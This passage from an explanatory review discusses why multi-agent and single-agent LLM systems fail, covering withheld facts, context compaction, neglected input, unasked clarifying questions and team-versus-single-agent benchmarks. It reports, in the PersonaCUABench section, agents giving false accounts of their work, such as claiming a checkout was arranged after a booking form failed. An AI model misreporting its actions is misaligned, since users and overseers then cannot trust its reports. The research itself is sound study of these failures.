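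Experts disagree even about the same run. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one and 16.2% by all three. Kim and colleagues conclude that many failures have several plausible causes. Some of the disagreement may only reflect differences in how strict the experts were, since they could mark as many steps as they liked.

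In and colleagues therefore score rankings instead of accuracy. They ask models to rank the steps, and a ranking scores higher when the steps that most experts marked come first, up to 1 for a perfect ranking. The best combinations of models scored 0.50 on Magentic-One runs and 0.82 on runs by automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

The researchers argue that models seemed to perform so poorly on Who&When because the dataset allows only one answer. This is partly convincing, but getting credit for ranking plausible candidates is easier than finding the one change that would have made the run succeed. Omissions have no separate score here either, but the experts also wrote down what the agent should have done at each marked step. A note such as "include the expiry date" would be a good starting point for testing an omission.

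### Checking each step against written rules

An omission is easier to find when there is a rule for what should have been there. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write such rules from the tools' specifications, any company policy and the trace itself. It checks each step against the rules that apply to it and records every violation with the evidence. A second model, the judge, then uses this record to choose the first failure that the team did not recover from. In one case, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that the number had to match the shop's data, recounted the options and found that the number did not match.

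The table shows how often the judge, GPT-5, found the right step on 170 failed runs, with the best setting of AgentRx for each group.

| Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Samples from MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The highest figure is the least impressive because most Flash runs have only a few steps to choose from. The gains on customer service and the mixed sample are more useful.

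Barke and colleagues also label the type of each failure, but they put omitted and invented information in the same category. Their customer-service runs include only one failure in that category, and AgentRx mislabelled it. AgentRx also mislabelled all 13 failures in which the agent lacked complete information about the request, a category closer to failure to ask. Evidently AgentRx can be fairly good at finding where a run went wrong without identifying missing information as the cause.

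Violations can also lead the judge to a later symptom rather than the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the supervisor planned as if a PDF had been downloaded when it had not. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the team at step 51.

### Inserting the missing message

A more direct way to find the cause is to change the run and see what happens. The developer restores every agent's context, and every file and database, to the moment before the decision. The agents then continue many times with the missing piece and many times without it. What the developer inserts depends on the suspected failure:

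- For withholding, add the fact to the sender's message: "The passport expired on 2 March."
- For failure to ask, add a question from the booking agent about the expiry date, and let the records agent answer.
- For ignored input, leave the warning where it is and start the booking agent's next output with an acknowledgement that the passport has expired.

The inserted text must be something the agent could have written at the time. "Don't buy the ticket" would be unfair, because it tells the booking agent what to do as well as what is true. The runs without the fact should also get an extra message, perhaps the traveller's place of birth, in case any new message makes the booking agent look at the passport again.

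If adding the date saves the trip, the missing date contributed to the failure. If it doesn't, the booking agent may be ignoring the date, or the trip may have failed for another reason. Adding a question about the date may work just as well, in which case either agent could have prevented the failure. The test shows which changes would have helped, but people still have to decide whose job it was to make them.

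Suppose the trip succeeds in 2 of 10 runs without the fact and in 8 of 10 with it. If the fact made no difference and the ten successes fell among the twenty runs at random, a gap at least this large would occur only 2.3% of the time, so ten runs of each kind are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. One run of each kind is much less reliable. Even if the true success rates were 20% and 80%, the run without the fact would fail and the run with it would succeed only 64% of the time.

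Ten runs of each kind give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 16 to 80 percentage points. With 100 runs of each kind and the same success rates, it would narrow to about 47 to 69 points. Smaller effects are easy to miss with ten runs. If successes rose only from 2 to 4 out of 10 with the fact, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 63% of the time.

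The test also cannot prove that the fact would have saved the original run. Suppose the true success rates are 20% without the fact and 80% with it. Out of 100 runs, 80 would fail without the fact and 80 would succeed with it. At most 20 of those successes would have happened anyway, so the fact would save at least 60 of the 80 failures, or 75%. The original run would probably have succeeded with the fact, but it might still have failed.

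The result also applies to only one traveller, one pair of agents and one point in the run. A claim about withholding in general would require the same test on many failed runs. A developer who tries twenty messages should expect one or two to look helpful by luck, so the promising ones are worth testing again on fresh runs.

### Studies that change a run and repeat it

Forced disclosure in HiddenBench and the descriptions of code changes in Xia and colleagues' Django experiment were both versions of this test, and both experiments ran the tasks to the end many times. But the researchers had designed the tasks so that the missing information would matter, whereas a developer usually starts with a failed run and several possible causes.

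Chen and colleagues' replay method starts from a failed run. A model proposes up to three suspect steps and predicts a correct output for each. The software replays the run to a suspect step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and monitors the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7% and the responsible step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct steps in 220 runs.

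The replay stops after three steps, so it doesn't measure whether the change would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues chose this limit partly because many failures come from the design of the whole system, and even a good correction may not lead to success. Steering an agent away from a mistake is a stronger intervention than giving it one missing fact. Chen and colleagues also describe FAMAS, an earlier method that repeats a failed task many times and looks for patterns across the runs. The repetition accounts for chance, but the patterns can't show what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message.

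In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, replaced one step in each with a faulty one and let the agents continue. If a run then failed, they knew the failure began at that step. They used these runs, along with natural failures and carefully checked successes, to train a small model, AgentForesight-7B, to detect errors while a team is still working. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies a faulty step and the agent responsible.

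On the researchers' own test set, AgentForesight-7B found the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones. The smaller model's main advantage is therefore that it raises far fewer false alarms, which is important for anyone who wants to interrupt a live run.

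AgentForesight-7B's results on Who&When may be weaker than they look. It scored 57.7% for identifying the decisive step and 73.1% for identifying the responsible agent, while GPT-4.1 scored 38.1% and 66.7%. These percentages fit 15 and 19 correct answers out of 26 for AgentForesight-7B, and 16 and 28 out of 42 for GPT-4.1. If the researchers counted only runs in which a model raised an alarm, GPT-4.1 found one more decisive step than AgentForesight-7B. The scores also can't be compared with the 14.2% in the original study, which counted every run.

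An alarm before the booking agent pays would be much more useful than a correct diagnosis afterwards. It is unclear how often AgentForesight-7B could raise one for a withheld fact, because its main results are divided by subject, not by type of error. To test this with the same method, researchers could delete one fact from one message in a successful run, let the agents continue many times, and count how often they fail. They would then have examples of missing information with a known cause, and could check how many the model catches in time.

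## Whether a single agent can fail in the same ways

All the failures described so far happened between agents, which suggests using only one. An agent that holds every fact in one context has no one to withhold information from and no peers to ignore. On this view, both failures come from dividing the work. HiddenBench seems to support this, since single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7% and groups with the facts divided among them averaged 30.1%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument in general terms. A single agent keeps one continuous record, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages, which lose information.

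The argument depends on the facts being in one context, and having only one agent does not guarantee that.

### Facts an agent leaves out of its own summary

When a long task fills the context, the software can cut off the oldest part or use compaction, in which the model writes a summary and continues from that. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' formal description, even a single agent loses part of its history once that history exceeds a maximum length.

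Suppose one agent now handles the whole trip to Nairobi. It opens the passport scan to get the number, which also puts the expiry date of 2 March into its context. It then compares flights until the context fills up, and the software prompts the model to summarize it. The summary includes the traveller's name, passport number and preferred airline, but not the expiry date. The agent continues from the summary and buys the useless ticket.

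This has the same structure as withholding. The fact was in one context, the model needed it in a later one, and it could have included the fact in the text passed between them. But after compaction the earlier context is gone, so the agent can't go back for the date, whereas the booking agent could have asked the records agent. A model summarising for itself can also see the whole task and what it planned to do next, which a teammate often can't. Summaries might therefore leave out fewer important facts than messages between agents do. To test this, researchers could put a fact in a long record, have a model either summarise the record for itself or brief a teammate, and count how often it includes the fact.

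The missing date counts as withholding if each context is treated as a separate party, but not if only separate agents are. Cemri and colleagues classify lost conversation history as a system design flaw. That label fits when the software cuts off text, but it fits less well when the model chose what to leave out. Under either label, the repair is much the same. The developer can require the summary to include any problem with the documents, or keep the original record where the agent can look things up.

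*MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether agents can still use evidence from earlier in a conversation, both when the conversation is very long and after compaction. GPT-5 was almost unaffected, with 76 of 100 cases correct at every stage. It used tools to retrieve evidence in a quarter of its recorded calls after compaction, which suggests that looking things up helps. Open models did much worse, but not always because of compaction. Two small Qwen models had already deteriorated badly in the long conversation and partly recovered after compaction, perhaps because the shorter context was easier to use. A larger Qwen model continued to decline after compaction.

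A model can also start copies of itself. A copy that begins with only a short prompt is in the same position as any other teammate, so a product that its maker calls a single agent may contain a team.

### Facts that stay in the context but are not used

A single agent with no peers can still fail in the same way as an agent that ignores a peer. Ignoring a peer does harm because a fact in the agent's context has no effect on its decision, and this can happen wherever the fact came from.

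Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, each split into small pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will need, then reveals at most one more fact per message, and the model replies each time. A model that answers before it learns about the melting might say three hours, when the correct answer is five.

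By the end of the conversation, a model that hasn't already found the answer has all the facts in its context, just as if they had come in one message. Yet across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across messages than with the original instruction. Rewording explains little of this drop, because scores stayed at 95% of the original level when the same pieces came as a list in one message. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost about as much as small ones, and so did the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

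Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad runs (the 10th). Good runs scored only 16% lower than with the original instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. They found that models answered too early, relied on their own earlier wrong answers, and gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Of these failures, neglecting the middle messages is most like ignoring input, while answering too early is more like failing to ask.

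Two further tests repeated the facts to see whether reminders would help. The table shows average scores on four of the six tasks.

| How the model receives the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of all the facts in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fact per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new fact per message, with all earlier facts repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
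| One fact per message, then all the facts again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, GPT-4o had just received every fact again in a single message, but it still scored 14 points lower than when it received a complete list at the start. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own answers. Those answers may have affected the model much as a wrong majority affects an agent in a debate.

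*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. It reports that a method based on this idea greatly reduces the loss. Such misunderstanding may well explain the early mistakes, but it is a less convincing explanation for the last row of the table, because by then the user has stated the whole request.

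Newer models have the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the facts came over several messages, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study, averaged over all six tasks, so the new set-up seems to be easier. Comparing Luna's loss with the 2025 figures would therefore exaggerate the progress since then.

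Li, Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's own replies contribute to the loss. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, only about a seventh of the average loss. Longer filler text worked just as well, so the gain did not come from shortening the context. Replacing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that involve calling software functions but lowered them by 13 points on coding tasks, where the earlier replies probably contained useful work.

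The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement raised the score. This probably overstates the effect of single replies, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and some would have improved by luck. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

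Agents also neglect the results of their own tool calls. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents that operate a web browser for a simulated user. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to book a trip for the wrong year and the passenger form failed, but the agent reported that it had arranged the checkout. In another, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash opened a source it needed for a workshop brief but made no meaningful use of it in its conclusions.

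Such false reports were common in runs where the agent did worse with the simulated user's wording of the request than with the benchmark's original instruction. The final reply did not match what had happened in 45% of these runs on information tasks and 26% on action tasks, such as sending an email or booking a stay. GPT-6 Astra's rates were lower, at 12% and 14%. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the agent ignored a tool result, since it may have misread a page or never checked the outcome.

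These agents rarely disregarded what the user had told them. In only 2.1% of the runs that went worse, the main cause was that the agent never acted on a requirement the user had stated. In 59.9%, the agent acted on the user's requirements but got at least one wrong. The split between these two groups is uncertain because a model labelled the runs, and its labels for whether an agent had acted on a requirement agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (kappa 0.30 and 0.55).

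An agent may have good reason to discount a peer's message, because the peer may be wrong, but it has much less reason to discount a failed form submission in its own browser. It is therefore often easier to call it a mistake when a single agent ignores a fact than when an agent in a debate ignores a peer.

### Single agents that do not ask

The argument for a single agent doesn't hold for clarifying questions, because a single agent can also fail to ask them. Cemri and colleagues' definition of this failure doesn't require another agent to have the missing information. A single agent usually works for a person, who may have left out something important, and the agent can guess instead of asking.

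In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took tasks that agents could at least partly complete, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. This produced 285 tasks with incomplete instructions from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs. The agent could question a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing information and otherwise told the agent to use its judgement.

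The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent asked at least one question. The figures in brackets show the rise in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent had a user to ask. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 (+32.0) | 87 (+6.5) | 81 (+22.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 (+31.0) | 48 (+7.1) | not reported |
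| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 (+32.0) | 79 (+5.9) | 11 (0.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 (+26.0) | 18 (+4.8) | 12 (+4.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 (+21.0) | 32 (+4.2) | 0 (−1.0) |

Agents could reliably infer the missing detail in 15 to 35 tasks from each benchmark, so even a perfect agent would not ask in every run. Still, three of the four models almost never asked on SWE-Bench Pro, while GPT-5.2 asked in most runs and solved 91% of the tasks, up from 69%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in about three quarters of its runs on the other two benchmarks but in only 11% of its software repairs, perhaps because it expected to find the answer in the code.

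Instructions changed how often agents asked. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it and waiting for questions, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only if necessary, it asked 124. Access to the user raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points with the first description and 16.7 points with the second.

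The wording of the incomplete instruction also matters. Agents often made confident wrong assumptions when the instruction used a vague phrase such as "the file", but leaving the detail out entirely could make the gap easier to notice.

*PersonaCUABench* tested newer models on requests that were incomplete in a more natural way. Li, Cao and colleagues gave a language model a profile, such as that of a retired person with little technical knowledge, and had it rewrite task instructions in that person's words. The same model then answered the agent's questions in character. The benchmark has 74 tasks, each requested by four simulated users. Across nine models, agents met an average of 68.9% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44.1% when a simulated user made the request.

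Most agents rarely asked questions during information tasks, such as finding and comparing products. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models asked in less than 5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. On action tasks, the share of runs with a question ranged from 2.8% for Grok 4.6 to 53.5% for Astra. Many of those questions were only requests for confirmation, often because the user had asked to review something first.

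Of the 609 questions that the nine models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Asking for something already in the context wastes a question and may also be a sign that the model neglected that information.

Li, Cao and colleagues then required Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the simulated users' requests did not improve (43.4% before, 42.1% after). On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. With only 36 tasks, this fall could be due to chance. But in all five runs that changed from success to failure, the simulated user had answered with a constraint that was not in the instruction.

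The simulated users misled agents in the main experiment too, so an invented answer can come from the user as well as from another agent. Of the users' answers, 78% added details that were not in the task, and 9% conflicted with it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the four simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed, while the run with the original instruction succeeded without the agent asking a question.

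The way the simulated users answered questions probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. In *LHAW*, the simulated user knew exactly what was missing and answered only questions about it, so asking helped a lot. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated user sometimes made up answers to questions that had no right answer. Real people may be more reliable than these simulated users about what year they are travelling, but they change their minds and forget details. The benefit of asking a real user probably lies somewhere between these results.

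In *PersonaCUABench*, better questions could also solve only part of the problem. In just 17.1% of the runs that went worse, the agent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned.

### Cognition and Anthropic on one agent or several

Two companies that build agents gave what looked like opposite advice in June 2025. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that most people should not build multi-agent systems. In an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he compared splitting up a task to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost as it passes from one agent to the next. His example is a copy of the video game *Flappy Bird*. If one agent drew the scenery and another drew the bird, each could do its job well and the pictures could still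 clash.

Yan recommends that agents share full traces instead of individual messages, according to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of his argument. An agent that sees only a description of its subtask doesn't know what other agents have already decided. Sharing full traces would prevent most withholding, but it works only if everything fits in one context, in which case a developer might as well use one agent.

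In an account of its research system from the same month, Anthropic presents teams as a way to do work that one agent can't do well. It recommends them for valuable tasks that involve a lot of parallel work, many complex tools, or more information than fits in one context.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Anthropic's own warning about work that needs a shared context covers most of what worried Yan. The companies were also thinking of different work. Several agents can read different web pages without interfering with each other, but agents that write parts of the same program have to make decisions that fit together, and CooperBench shows that they often fail to.

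Cognition has since moved towards this middle position. Yan (2026) returned to the subject in April in *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a short guide for founders, the revised rule is that extra agents may research or review as long as only one agent writes. Anthropic's advice has changed little since 2025.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

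The 90.2% gain in Anthropic's research test doesn't settle the dispute, because teams used far more tokens than single agents. For a fairer comparison, Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to give both the same budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025 or shortly before, on six benchmarks. They gave every system the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

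They tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work separately and software combines their results. Centralised teams have a supervisor. In decentralised teams, the agents discuss the task with each other. Hybrid teams have a supervisor and let the other agents talk to each other. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared with a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
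|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 0.629 | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | not given | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | not given | −2% | −15% |
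| PlanCraft (crafting items in *Minecraft*) | 0.568 | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Teams clearly outperformed a single agent only on financial analysis, where team members could search different sources at the same time. The single agent went through sources one by one and didn't search widely enough. The teams' small gains on web research and office tasks depended on choosing the right kind of team. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, each system attempted only 20 tasks, so small differences mean little.

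PlanCraft shows why a team can do worse than a single agent even if the team's agents communicate perfectly. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because the recipe took one step to look up and all the agents could see the inventory. The team used its limited steps for coordination instead of the task.

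The independent teams lost the most on PlanCraft, and their agents couldn't message each other, so withholding information does not explain that loss. Teams that could communicate did better, but still much worse than a single agent. So when a team loses to a single agent, the reason may not be a communication failure.

The budgets were also not fully equal, because Kim, Gu and colleagues matched the number of steps each system could take, not the number of tokens it used. They report that coordination added 58% for independent teams, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams, relative to a single agent. If this reflects extra computation, some of the gain on financial analysis may have come from that computation. A stricter test would also let the single agent keep working until it had used as many tokens as the team.

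Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a useful warning but not a firm rule, since decentralised teams still gained a little on WorkBench, where single agents scored 62.9%. If the threshold holds, stronger models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, though developers may then give teams harder ones. The researchers' statistical model identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out test cases. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better for choosing between designs than for predicting how well one will work.

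*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) considers how many agents to use once a developer has decided on a team. On its app-building tasks, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, but total token use kept rising as the team grew. The result does not show whether eight agents would outperform one with the same total budget.

### Which parts of the claim hold

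By definition, an agent with one unbroken context can't withhold a fact from itself, and an agent without peers can't ignore them. But using a single agent protects a developer less than this suggests. The agent may split into several contexts when it writes a summary or starts a copy of itself, and it may neglect a fact that never left its context.

A single agent usually does better than a team when the facts fit comfortably in its context and each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft. A team can do better when the work consists of separate searches, as in financial analysis. These results do not show whether a single agent neglects facts more or less often than a team on the same task. To find out, researchers would have to give both the same facts and count how many affected each one's final decision.

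A single agent can also guess when it should ask a question. The failure may even be harder to catch than in a team, because no other agent is there to notice the guess.
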